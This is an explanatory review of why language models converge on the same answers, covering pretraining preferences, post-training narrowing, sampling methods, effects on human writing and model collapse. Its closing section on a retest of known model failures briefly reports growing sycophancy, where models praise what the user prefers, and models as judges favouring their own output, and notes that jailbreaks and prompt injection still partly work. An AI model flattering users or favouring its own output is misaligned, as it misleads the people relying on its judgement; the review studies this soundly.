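Many of the answers that models converge on seem to come from pretraining, and post-training then makes models give those answers far more often. Researchers disagree about which stage of post-training narrows the answers most, partly because they measure the narrowing differently. Users can get some of the variety back by asking for several answers at once. Developers can also change how they train models, though the clearest evidence that this works comes from small models.

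### Favourites in the base model

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) report that base models already have strong favourite answers, but the simplest prompts don't reveal them. The researchers asked three base models for metaphors on five topics. Because a base model only continues text, the simplest prompt was an unfinished sentence, "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". Llama 3.1 8B compared time to many different things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", as an assistant's reply might, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of 100 completions. OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. All three models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, though less consistently.

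These models had not been through post-training, so post-training can't have created the preferences. But the experiment doesn't show that human writing created them either. Recent pretraining text includes a lot of chatbot output, and a phrase like "Happy to help" may prompt a base model to imitate a chatbot. Fortier and colleagues suggest that exposure to such output may explain why Qwen3 converged with less prompting than the others. They did not analyse the pretraining text, and a preliminary check found that an image's frequency in such text was not enough to predict which image a model would favour.

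### The step from base model to assistant

Supervised fine-tuning seems to strengthen a model's existing preferences more easily than it creates new ones. Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they tested. This taught the model the format without suggesting any images for those topics, and it still clearly favoured one image for four of the five.

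They then added one metaphor per topic to the training examples. When the added metaphor was already the model's favourite, it made up 48% to 92% of the new answers, depending on the topic. When it was the model's sixth most common, it made up only 1% to 12%. One deliberately odd example compared time to a sandwich, but the model went on comparing time to a river. Fine-tuning could make an odd image the new favourite only when the training set contained five to seven copies of it, which is still fewer than 1% of the examples.

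The One-Word Census also found the largest change at this stage. Parikh gave the 96 prompts to copies of three open models saved after each stage of training. The table shows how often each copy gave the most common answer among the census's 105 models.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
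| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

The first step looks larger than it is, because a base model often fails to answer the question. Parikh therefore also compared the probabilities each model gave to about six common answers in each category, which doesn't require the model to write anything. The base models already ranked the census favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In the largest model, fine-tuning left that figure at 68% but increased the favourite's share of the probability from 44% to 58%, so the most likely answers stayed much the same but the model gave them more consistently.

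"Serendipity", the most common response to "Pick a word" in the census, is a partial exception. The OLMo 3.1 32B base model never gave it in 199 attempts. After supervised fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14%, and later training reduced it to 2%. The word appears in only 395 of 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. Some of those examples include an invented tool that returns random words, and "serendipity" was the word it returned most often. The model may have learned the answer from these examples, but Parikh did not test this by retraining it without them.

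### Why researchers blame different stages

The stage that causes the most narrowing depends on the training data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared three versions of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3: Think, which reasons in writing before it answers; Instruct, which answers directly; and RL-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Each version gave 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, and the researchers used embeddings to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how each stage changed that variety, as a percentage of the base model's.

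| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think learned from examples written by just two other models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned copy of Think and then trained on examples from a wider range of sources, which restored about 40% of the lost variety. Preference training then removed much of what Instruct had regained, and both versions ended up with about a third of the base model's variety. The broader data therefore affected when the loss happened more than it affected the final result. However, Instruct also had an extra round of fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

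Other work attributes more of the loss to preference training. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the variety of poem continuations from the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 at different stages of training. The variety score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. Supervised fine-tuning removed more percentage points, but each stage roughly halved the score. In the census, preference training moved the smaller Tulu model slightly away from the common answers, but Liu's study of repeated answers found the larger increase in repetition at preference training.

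Two reasonable measures can give conflicting results even for the same model. Suppose a base model gives five answers equally often. After supervised fine-tuning, it gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20%, and after preference training the split is 98% to 2%.

| Measure | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that two answers match | 20% | 68% | 96% |
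| Chance that ten answers all match | about 0% | 11% | 82% |

Researchers would blame supervised fine-tuning if they compared pairs of answers, but preference training if they counted the questions with ten identical answers, as Liu did.

Measured diversity also depends on whether the measure captures wording or meaning. In fiction, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Measuring only wording would have suggested that post-training made the stories more diverse.

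### How a taste for typical text narrows the answers

Zhang and colleagues propose that human raters cause some of the narrowing because they prefer text that feels familiar. Preference training can turn a small preference of this kind into a large effect.

If a developer trained a model only to maximise its reward, the ideal result would be a model that always gave the single highest-scoring answer, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains. Developers usually prevent this by penalizing the model for moving away from a reference model, typically the version from before this stage. The training then maximises

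$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

- $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives answer $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's probability for the same answer.
- $r(y)$ is the reward for the answer.
- $\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models are identical.
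- $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

The best solution is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term is fixed, and the second is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Direct preference optimisation aims for the same solution.

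Now suppose that raters reward typical text as well as good text. Zhang and colleagues use the reference model's log-probability to represent how typical an answer is:

$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text. Substituting this reward into the solution gives

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

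If the reference model gives two equally good answers 60% and 40% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to one. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 6, so the odds become $1.5^6$, or about 11.4 to one, and the probabilities become about 92% and 8%. Halving $\beta$ raises the exponent to 11 and the more likely answer's probability to 99%. The effect is like lowering the temperature, except that it applies to whole answers and training makes it permanent.

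The researchers estimated $\alpha$ from 6,874 pairs of answers in a public set of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters still tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, and the estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure typicality.

These estimates support the idea that raters favour typical text, but they don't show how much narrowing results. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, and raters may favour clear writing that is also more typical. The researchers measured typicality per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average per token, the effect shrinks as answers get longer. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent would be 6.7 for a one-token answer but only about 1.1 for a 50-token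 answer. The theory concerns preference training, so it can't explain the losses at supervised fine-tuning.

### When the training target is itself narrow

Answers can narrow even if raters have no taste for typical text. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, calculate what common training settings would produce if training worked perfectly. For two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the solution above implies

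$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

If both answers are equally likely under the reference model, a small difference in reward can make one far more likely than the other. With a difference of 0.1 and $\beta = 0.001$, which the paper describes as a commonly used value, the higher-reward answer becomes $e^{100}$, or more than $10^{43}$, times as likely.

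Equal rewards don't restore variety either. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, every correct answer usually earns one point, so the exponential equals 1 and the ratio between two correct answers' probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. If that model uses one valid method 99 times as often as another, perfect training preserves the imbalance for any value of $\beta$.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how such training could worsen the imbalance. A real network may be unable to reach the ideal distribution. In that case, when $\beta$ is small, training favours any version of the model that is correct slightly more often, even if it achieves this by repeating one solution.

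These results describe where training leads if it continues long enough, but developers usually stop much earlier. Karouzos and colleagues' Think model became slightly more varied during reinforcement learning, even though it had no penalty at that stage. But for Instruct, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety on school-level mathematics.

### Does a higher temperature help?

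Users who can change a model's settings can raise its temperature, but this usually adds little variety. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that models still gave similar answers at high temperatures. They attribute part of the problem to the hidden markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, an explanation that would fit the effect of "Happy to help" on base models.

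Asking for something unusual doesn't solve the problem either. When Parikh asked for an unusual fruit, models named three times as many different fruits as when he asked for any fruit, but most of the answers were still durian or rambutan.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized Sampling, the method Zhang and colleagues' paper is named after, prompts the model for several answers at once and a probability for each. Their ready-made prompt is for five responses, sampled at random from either the full range of possible answers or the unlikely end, where each has a probability below 10%. Software can then pick one of the five for the user.

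The idea is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request. Asked for one joke, it tells a familiar one, but a typical response to a request for a range of jokes has to contain several. In tests, models asked for one US state at a time kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. When asked for states with probabilities, Claude Sonnet 4 gave probabilities that closely matched how often the states appeared in a large collection of web text.

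In an example from the Verbalized Sampling paper, a model given the opening "Without a goodbye" wrote three stories in a row in which a woman with the familiar name Elara vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, the stories were about a friend's email, the last star in the universe and a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song.

Across poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much measured variety as ordinary prompting. Larger models gained more. The Tulu model's variety score, which had fallen to 10.8%, rose to about 30%, two thirds of the base model's score.

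| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) is less favourable to Verbalized Sampling. It compared the method with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions that have many answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request scored 93% for coverage and Zhang and colleagues' original prompt scored 78%. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores were 92% and 89%. Asking for a list is a sensible first step, and adding probabilities may help with creative work.

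The basic version of Verbalized Sampling lowered the quality scores that another model gave the writing, but the drop was smaller for larger models. Asking a larger model to reason first, or to produce its answers over several turns, raised both quality and variety. On questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US state, accuracy stayed close to 100%. Very long lists can reduce quality, so the researchers asked for only five creative pieces at a time.

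Greater variety can also make a model's output more useful as training data. Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 mathematics problems, then trained smaller models on those problems. The smaller models averaged 32.8% on three tests beforehand. Training on problems written one at a time lowered the average to 30.6%, while training on problems written as a plain list raised it to 34.3%, and training on problems from the basic version of Verbalized Sampling raised it to 36.1%.

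### Training for variety

Developers can change the reward so that the ideal model is more varied. GX-Chen and colleagues' method increases the reward for good answers that the reference model rarely gives. For a good answer $y$, the new reward is

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

where $z$ is another good answer that the reference model gives often. In the earlier example of two equally good answers at 60% and 40%, with $\beta = 0.1$, the less common one would receive a bonus of $0.1 \times \ln 1.5$, or about 0.04. That is just enough to make them equally likely. The researchers report improvements in both quality and variety for language models and for models that design molecules.

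Others change the penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that reversing the direction of the KL divergence does not reliably preserve variety, because the reward and the size of the penalty matter more. Li et al. (2026) disagree in *The Choice of Divergence*, calling that choice a powerful tool for keeping reasoning models diverse. *PRISM* (2026) instead trains the model so that users can adjust its variety on demand, and reports that this also preserves variety during later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

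Ordinary supervised fine-tuning can also work if it uses enough varied human answers. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) tested this on three large opinion surveys. They gave four small models a description of a demographic group and asked how a member would answer each question. To measure variety, they divided the chance that two of the model's answers match by the chance that two people's answers match. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's. For example, if people split evenly among four options, two people's answers match 25% of the time. If a model gives those options probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, two of its answers match 52% of the time, so its ratio is about 2.1.

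Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 human answers, all four were within 10% of the human level of 1 on all three surveys. Smaller amounts of data could move a model further from that level. Qwen3.5-2B started closest to it, but its ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 early in training before it recovered.

Of the same four models, two wrote less varied programs than human programmers and two wrote more varied ones. Fine-tuning on human programs moved all four towards the human level, so supervised fine-tuning does not always reduce variety. The researchers also prove that the difference between the two matching probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A model that learns the human distribution closely enough must therefore be about as varied as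 people.

A ratio of 1 does not guarantee that the model gives the right answers. If 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B, a model with the opposite shares also scores 1. The method also needs a large set of human answers to similar questions. Surveys provide this, but it is harder to find for requests such as a motto for a self-help page. The study did not test whether the variety would survive later preference training.

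### When sameness is wanted

Some of the variety in a base model consists of mistakes. On school-level mathematics, the OLMo 3 base model was right in 56% of attempts and Think in 93%, so Think's answers were bound to be more alike. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among only the correct answers. On one programming test, less than 10% of the loss in variety remained after this adjustment, although the structure of Think's correct programs was still more uniform. The share of the loss that remained was 57% to 64% on mathematics and 83% on a test of following detailed instructions.

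This kind of narrowing does little harm to people who want one reliable answer, but it makes repeated attempts less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on school-level mathematics by 24 percentage points, but it raised Think's by only 0.4.

For fiction, the benefits and drawbacks fall on different people. Think and Instruct produced the equivalent of about 2.6 distinct stories in 16 attempts, down from 6.9 for the base model, but a judging model rated their stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety, but its stories were no better than the base model's. Someone who wants a single story is therefore better off with Think or Instruct, even if many other people receive much the same one.

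Sameness is hardest to justify on questions where people reasonably disagree. On a set of prompts about contested values, Think lost 78% of its variety, well above its average loss. The study's measures can't show which viewpoints disappeared, so a developer who restored the variety would still have to check that those viewpoints had returned.

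## Does the sameness spread to human writing and argument?

People who write with a model's help tend to produce more similar texts, though the effect in controlled experiments is small. There is weaker evidence that people's unassisted language is changing, and very little that their thinking is. Each of these claims could be true without the next, though people discussing AI and sameness often treat them as one. For example, thirty students could hand in much the same chatbot essay and still think, and write on their own, as differently from one another as before.

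### Writing with a model's suggestions

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, a second could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories, at first without knowing which writers had access to AI.

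Access to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings, which covered factors such as a publisher's likely interest, by 9.0%. Most of the gains went to people who had scored low on a separate creativity test. But the stories in both assisted groups were closer to the average story in their group. On a 100-point scale, similarity rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with up to five. Doshi and Hauser also express these increases as 10.7% and 8.9% of the 8.1-point range among unassisted stories, which are not percentage increases in similarity itself.

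Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using the tool but readers get a narrower range of stories. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, they and their co-authors found the same pattern in caption contests and collaborative storytelling.

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 freelance writers, who produced 300 argumentative essays on ten topics. Each writer worked under three conditions: alone, with the base model GPT-3, and with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. When working with a model, writers could press a key to see five possible continuations. Each model contributed about a third of the text in the essays written with it.

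The average overlap between the essays' key points was 0.154 when people wrote alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT, about 8%, was statistically significant. Writers used the two models equally often, so InstructGPT's larger effect probably came from its less varied suggestions. This fits the evidence that post-training narrows the range of a model's answers.

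Both experiments used models that are now old and gave everyone in a group the same tool. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment with 300 plots from ten AI personas. Its results suggest that the loss of variety may come from setting up a model the same way for everyone.

The way people use a model also seems to matter. In a randomised trial reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, essays by people who relied heavily on a model formed their own cluster. People who only asked for advice, or used the model like a search tool, wrote essays closer to the unassisted ones. However, if participants chose how much to rely on the model, the heavy users may have differed from the others to begin with. In earlier experiments cited in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large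 language models cannot simulate* (2026), people kept more original ideas if they thought alone before consulting a model.

### What happens with repeated use

Finding out whether the effect grows takes more than a single writing session. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) followed stories over many rounds in networks of AI agents, people or both. The AI-only network began with the most varied stories and gradually lost variety. The mixed network began with about as much variety as the human one but ended with the most of the three, so working alongside AI doesn't always reduce variety. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that most earlier studies covered only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and users.

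Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, approach the question mathematically. They represent a style as a set of probabilities for features such as word choices and sentence patterns. In one version of their model, each author's style settles at

$$p_i^* = (1-\lambda)\,r_i + \lambda q$$

where $r_i$ is the style that author $i$ prefers, $q$ is the style of a shared language model, and $\lambda$ is the pressure to conform to it, from 0 to 1. Suppose one author prefers "but" to "however" 90% of the time and another 50% of the time. If $\lambda$ is 0.75 for both, the gap between them shrinks from 40 percentage points to 10, whatever the language model prefers. The gap disappears only if $\lambda$ is 1.

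Retraining the shared language model on the writers' own work changes $q$ but leaves the gap the same if everyone faces the same pressure. Personalised models can preserve more variety. Thejaswi and colleagues also derive a version of Doshi and Hauser's dilemma, in which writers gain clarity and fluency by conforming but ignore the value that their distinctive style has for others, so they may conform too much. All these results come from equations and synthetic simulations. The paper identifies what the outcome depends on but can't predict it, because it doesn't estimate $\lambda$ for real writers.

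### Arguments in public debate

In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared human and model essays on the same contested questions. They collected 1,039 short essays that the *New York Times* had invited for 195 debates and gave the questions to five leading models. Another model then identified each essay's main argument and judged which arguments substantially overlapped.

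In samples of equal size, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models' arguments. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene but giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers argued this, while others discussed cultural differences in hygiene or the meaning of religious purification.

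Asking each model for a varied set of essays raised the unique share to between 45% and 82%, depending on the model. But a typical model still covered only about half of the distinct arguments people had made, and many of its additional arguments matched nothing in the human essays.

The newspaper's editors had invited these contributors, presumably in part because they disagreed with one another. Their essays were probably more varied than those of randomly chosen readers, which makes them a demanding comparison for the models. Every essay in the study was written entirely by a person or entirely by a model, so the study shows how a debate might narrow if contributors handed over the whole task, but it doesn't measure the effect of partial help.

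In a part of the study closer to assisted writing, the researchers gave models a human writer's main argument, tone and a short biography, and asked for an essay from that person's perspective. In debates where several people shared a main argument, 41% of the supporting points in the human essays were unique, compared with an average of 18% when the same model wrote on behalf of different people. Someone who brings their own thesis to a chatbot may therefore still receive the same reasons as other people who argue that thesis.

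Models may also soften disagreement. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed citation sentences from 1,746 language-research papers and had six models fill the gaps. About 19% of the original sentences disagreed with the cited work or contrasted it with the paper's own, compared with 11% to 17% of the models' replacements. As in the debate study, no one revised the models' text.

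### Counting excess words in published papers

Authors often don't disclose that they used a model, so researchers use changes in vocabulary to estimate how many did. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that epidemiologists use to estimate excess deaths.

1. Count the share of abstracts that contain a given word each year.
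2. Extend the trend from before chatbots became common, to estimate the share expected without them.
3. Subtract the expected share from the observed one.

*Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that the share of abstracts containing the word "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than expected. If nothing else made the word more popular, models must have processed at least 4.5% of abstracts. The true share is probably higher, because a model can edit an abstract without adding that word. Counting abstracts that contain any of several marker words raises the minimum, which is 13.5% for 2024 in the published version.

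During the Covid pandemic, the words that suddenly became common were mostly related to the disease, such as "respiratory". The words that suddenly became common in 2024 were mostly stylistic, such as "delves" and "crucial", and a new research topic would not explain their rise.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, show that the simple gap is much too low. It misses assisted papers that would have contained the marker word anyway. Let $\beta$ be the share of papers written with a model's help, and let $p_{\mathrm{human}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{LLM}}$ be the shares of unassisted and assisted papers that contain the word. The observed share is then

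$$q = (1-\beta)\,p_{\mathrm{human}} + \beta\,p_{\mathrm{LLM}}$$

Since $p_{\mathrm{LLM}}$ can't exceed 1,

$$\beta \;\geq\; \frac{q - p_{\mathrm{human}}}{1 - p_{\mathrm{human}}}$$

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%. The formula gives a minimum assisted share of 0.17/0.67, or about 25%. If the group of marker words is large enough, nearly every assisted text contains at least one, so $p_{\mathrm{LLM}}$ is close to 1 and the minimum is a reasonable estimate of the true share. By this method, 68% of biomedical abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of a model's help in December 2025.

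A model's help with one section can be enough to put a paper in the 89%, so the figure is not the share of papers that models wrote. For 255-word passages, the estimate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections.

The projection also becomes less reliable with time. Authors who write without help may pick up the words models overuse from their reading, which would make the estimate too high, or avoid them, which would make it too low. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) treats the gap as a minimum estimate of direct use only if authors are not imitating the style. The high estimates are still plausible. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a publisher's survey from mid-2025 in which more than 70% of respondents used models for writing assistance.

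These figures show widespread use, which doesn't by itself prove that papers are more alike, but the same study found one clear sign of convergence. Before 2023, marker words were much rarer in papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers than in papers from countries where most are. By 2025, they were about equally common in both. Some of this convergence may benefit researchers who write in a second language.

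Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts of several types and found that language models are making writing styles more similar. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the overall meaning did not change. The result is therefore stronger evidence that wording is becoming more similar than that ideas are.

### Language without the tool

To test whether people's own language is changing, researchers need words that no model helped to produce. Padmakumar and He recorded every keystroke, so they could separate what people typed from what the model wrote. Working with a model did not affect the text people typed themselves. That is evidence against an immediate effect, but it doesn't rule out a gradual one.

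Speech offers another test, because people can't paste a chatbot's words into a spontaneous conversation. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) examined podcasts from before and after ChatGPT's release. The researchers estimated how often each word that ChatGPT favours would have been used without ChatGPT, by combining other words whose use had followed a similar course before the release. They report a measurable influence. This method is stronger than looking at a trend alone, but it assumes that nothing else affected the favoured words differently from the comparison words after the release.

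*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found that word choices in unscripted English speech had moved towards those of language models, but only moderately and only for some words. "Delve", the best-known marker in written text, did not rise significantly. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Models may favour words that were already becoming popular, in which case those words might have spread in speech without chatbots.

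A more direct test is to give people a model and then take it away, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) did with 61 students in *When ChatGPT is gone*. About half used ChatGPT for creative tasks on days two to six, while the rest worked alone. Everyone worked without it on days one, seven and 30.

Students with ChatGPT produced more creative ideas while they had it. This advantage disappeared on day seven, but their ideas remained more alike. On day one, the average similarity was 0.35 in the ChatGPT group and 0.36 in the other group. On day 30, it was 0.39 in the ChatGPT group and 0.33 in the other.

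If this result holds up, it is good evidence that using a model can affect later unassisted work. But the study was small, and on day 30 it used a single task, listing uses for a sponge. The paper is also inconsistent about that day's results, marking the difference in novelty between the groups as significant in one table and not significant in another. The finding would need replication in a larger study before it could support a claim about people in general.

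### Claims about thought

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) makes the fullest case that models could make people think alike. The version published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in March 2026 is an opinion paper, according to Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, an article from the researchers' university.

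Sourati and colleagues argue that models learn from text that overrepresents wealthy, English-speaking societies, and favour the most common patterns in it. Because millions of people receive similar suggestions from a few models, they may come to see those suggestions as the normal way to express or judge something. The researchers think this could extend to reasoning. If people learn to treat a chatbot's step-by-step explanations as the correct form of reasoning, they may rely less on intuition or association.

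The strongest cited evidence for an effect on beliefs is an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises it: 1,506 people received a writing assistant that favoured one side of a debate, and the assistant influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. This shows that a deliberately slanted tool can persuade people. Ordinary chatbots would make people's opinions more alike only if the chatbots leaned the same way and the effect lasted.

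Some of the other evidence comes from text written with AI help. In one experiment, Indian participants who used AI suggestions wrote about topics such as food more like American participants did. Another study found weaker memory and less connected brain activity in people who used a model to write essays. That may be a reason to worry about learning, but it doesn't show that people's thoughts became more alike. Sourati and colleagues themselves write that "we lack longitudinal studies" of changes in memory and reasoning.

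*The convergence paradox* identifies a logical gap in many such claims. The collective diversity of a set of texts can fall without any change in how the people who submitted them think. Bietti and Bangerter (2026), in *Will the widespread use of large language models in scientific writing*, give a reason to expect the two to be connected. They argue that scientific writing is a form of thinking, so a researcher who delegates the writing may also do less of the thinking. This is plausible, but it is an argument about what could happen, and it offers little basis for judging whether researchers would end up thinking alike.

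### When models learn from model text

Generated text can also affect later models. When developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier ones, rare cases tend to disappear first. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this process, called model collapse, in *Nature* in 2024.

Sampling explains why. Suppose an unusual phrase appears in one of every 1,000 sentences a model writes. A sample of 1,000 sentences has about a 37% chance of not containing it. A new model trained only on a sample without the phrase has no example to learn from and will probably omit it too. A phrase that appears in one sentence in ten is almost certain to appear in the sample. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain much rarer phrases and facts.

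The usual reply is that developers can keep human text in the training data. If they add generated text to the original data instead of replacing it, the rare phrase stays in every later model's training data. Its share may still shrink, so this limits the problem but may not eliminate it. Severe collapse therefore depends on replacing the original data, which developers can avoid. Thejaswi and colleagues' equations don't capture the loss of rare phrases, because they update the shared model from an exact average of authors' styles, with no random sampling.

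False information can persist even if nobody retrains a model. In *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026), four models repeatedly wrote short articles about 12 factual topics from a mix of accurate and inaccurate material. From the third round, some writers received articles from the previous round, while others received the same amount of outside material. All of them also still received three false accounts for every correct one.

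After five rounds, the complete false claim appeared in 92 of 96 articles when the models reused earlier ones, compared with 85 of 96 when they did not. But the number of articles that endorsed the claim fell from 22 to 14. In one example, the false accounts supplied to the models placed a NASA briefing in Houston instead of Washington. With reuse, all eight final articles mentioned Houston without rejecting or endorsing it. They said others had reported it, which still gave the next writer the false location.

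The increase was only seven articles, and six of them came from one model, Kimi K2.6. The false claim was already in 89% of articles without reuse, because it kept appearing in the outside material. For the same reason, correcting individual articles had limited benefit. In a separate test, the researcher removed false details from earlier articles wherever the rest could stay unchanged. In two rounds of testing on the 12 topics, the models still repeated the false claim without rejecting it about three quarters of the time, almost exactly as often as before.

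## Which documented failures last, and which fade within months?

Failures on tasks with a checkable right answer, such as counting letters, have mostly faded or weakened, while failures of taste and judgement have tended to last. The broadest evidence comes from Queen and Zou, who retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 newer models. Their retest covers only failures researchers already knew about, and other work from 2026 has found problems it could miss, including occasional errors on very easy questions.

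### How a finding expires

The 50 findings come from papers that appeared between late 2022 and late 2025, according to *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"), an article by Gubailovsky (2026) in the Russian magazine TechInsider. The findings cover topics from reasoning and long documents to cultural bias and the use of models as judges. Eight developers released the 20 newer models between July 2024 and September 2026. The set includes large and small models, with open and closed weights.

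For each finding, Queen and Zou ran the same set-up on the newer models and compared the result with the original. The comparison gives a relative effect size,

$$e = \frac{\text{effect in the newer model}}{\text{effect in the original paper}}$$

which is 1 if the effect is as strong as in the paper and 0 if it is gone. They then fitted a trend line to show how $e$ changed with the models' release dates, and took the line's value on 30 September 2026. If that value was a fifth or less, they classified the finding as expired.

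Suppose a paper reported that adding an irrelevant sentence to the prompt raised a model's error rate by 50 percentage points. If the trend for newer models has fallen to 15 points, $e$ is 15/50 = 0.3 and the finding has weakened. If the trend has fallen to 10 points or less, the finding has expired, although a 10-point rise in errors could still matter to someone who uses the model.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
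|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, failing at arithmetic in other number bases, missing facts in the middle of a long text, inventing citations, abandoning a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Failing questions that require two linked facts, losing track of instructions over several turns, inventing package names, hallucinating in niche subjects |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
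| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Judges favouring their own output, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven random numbers |

Another failure that has weakened is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" can't answer a question that starts from B. Models have also become harder to manipulate with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety rules) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads), though both attacks still work to some extent.

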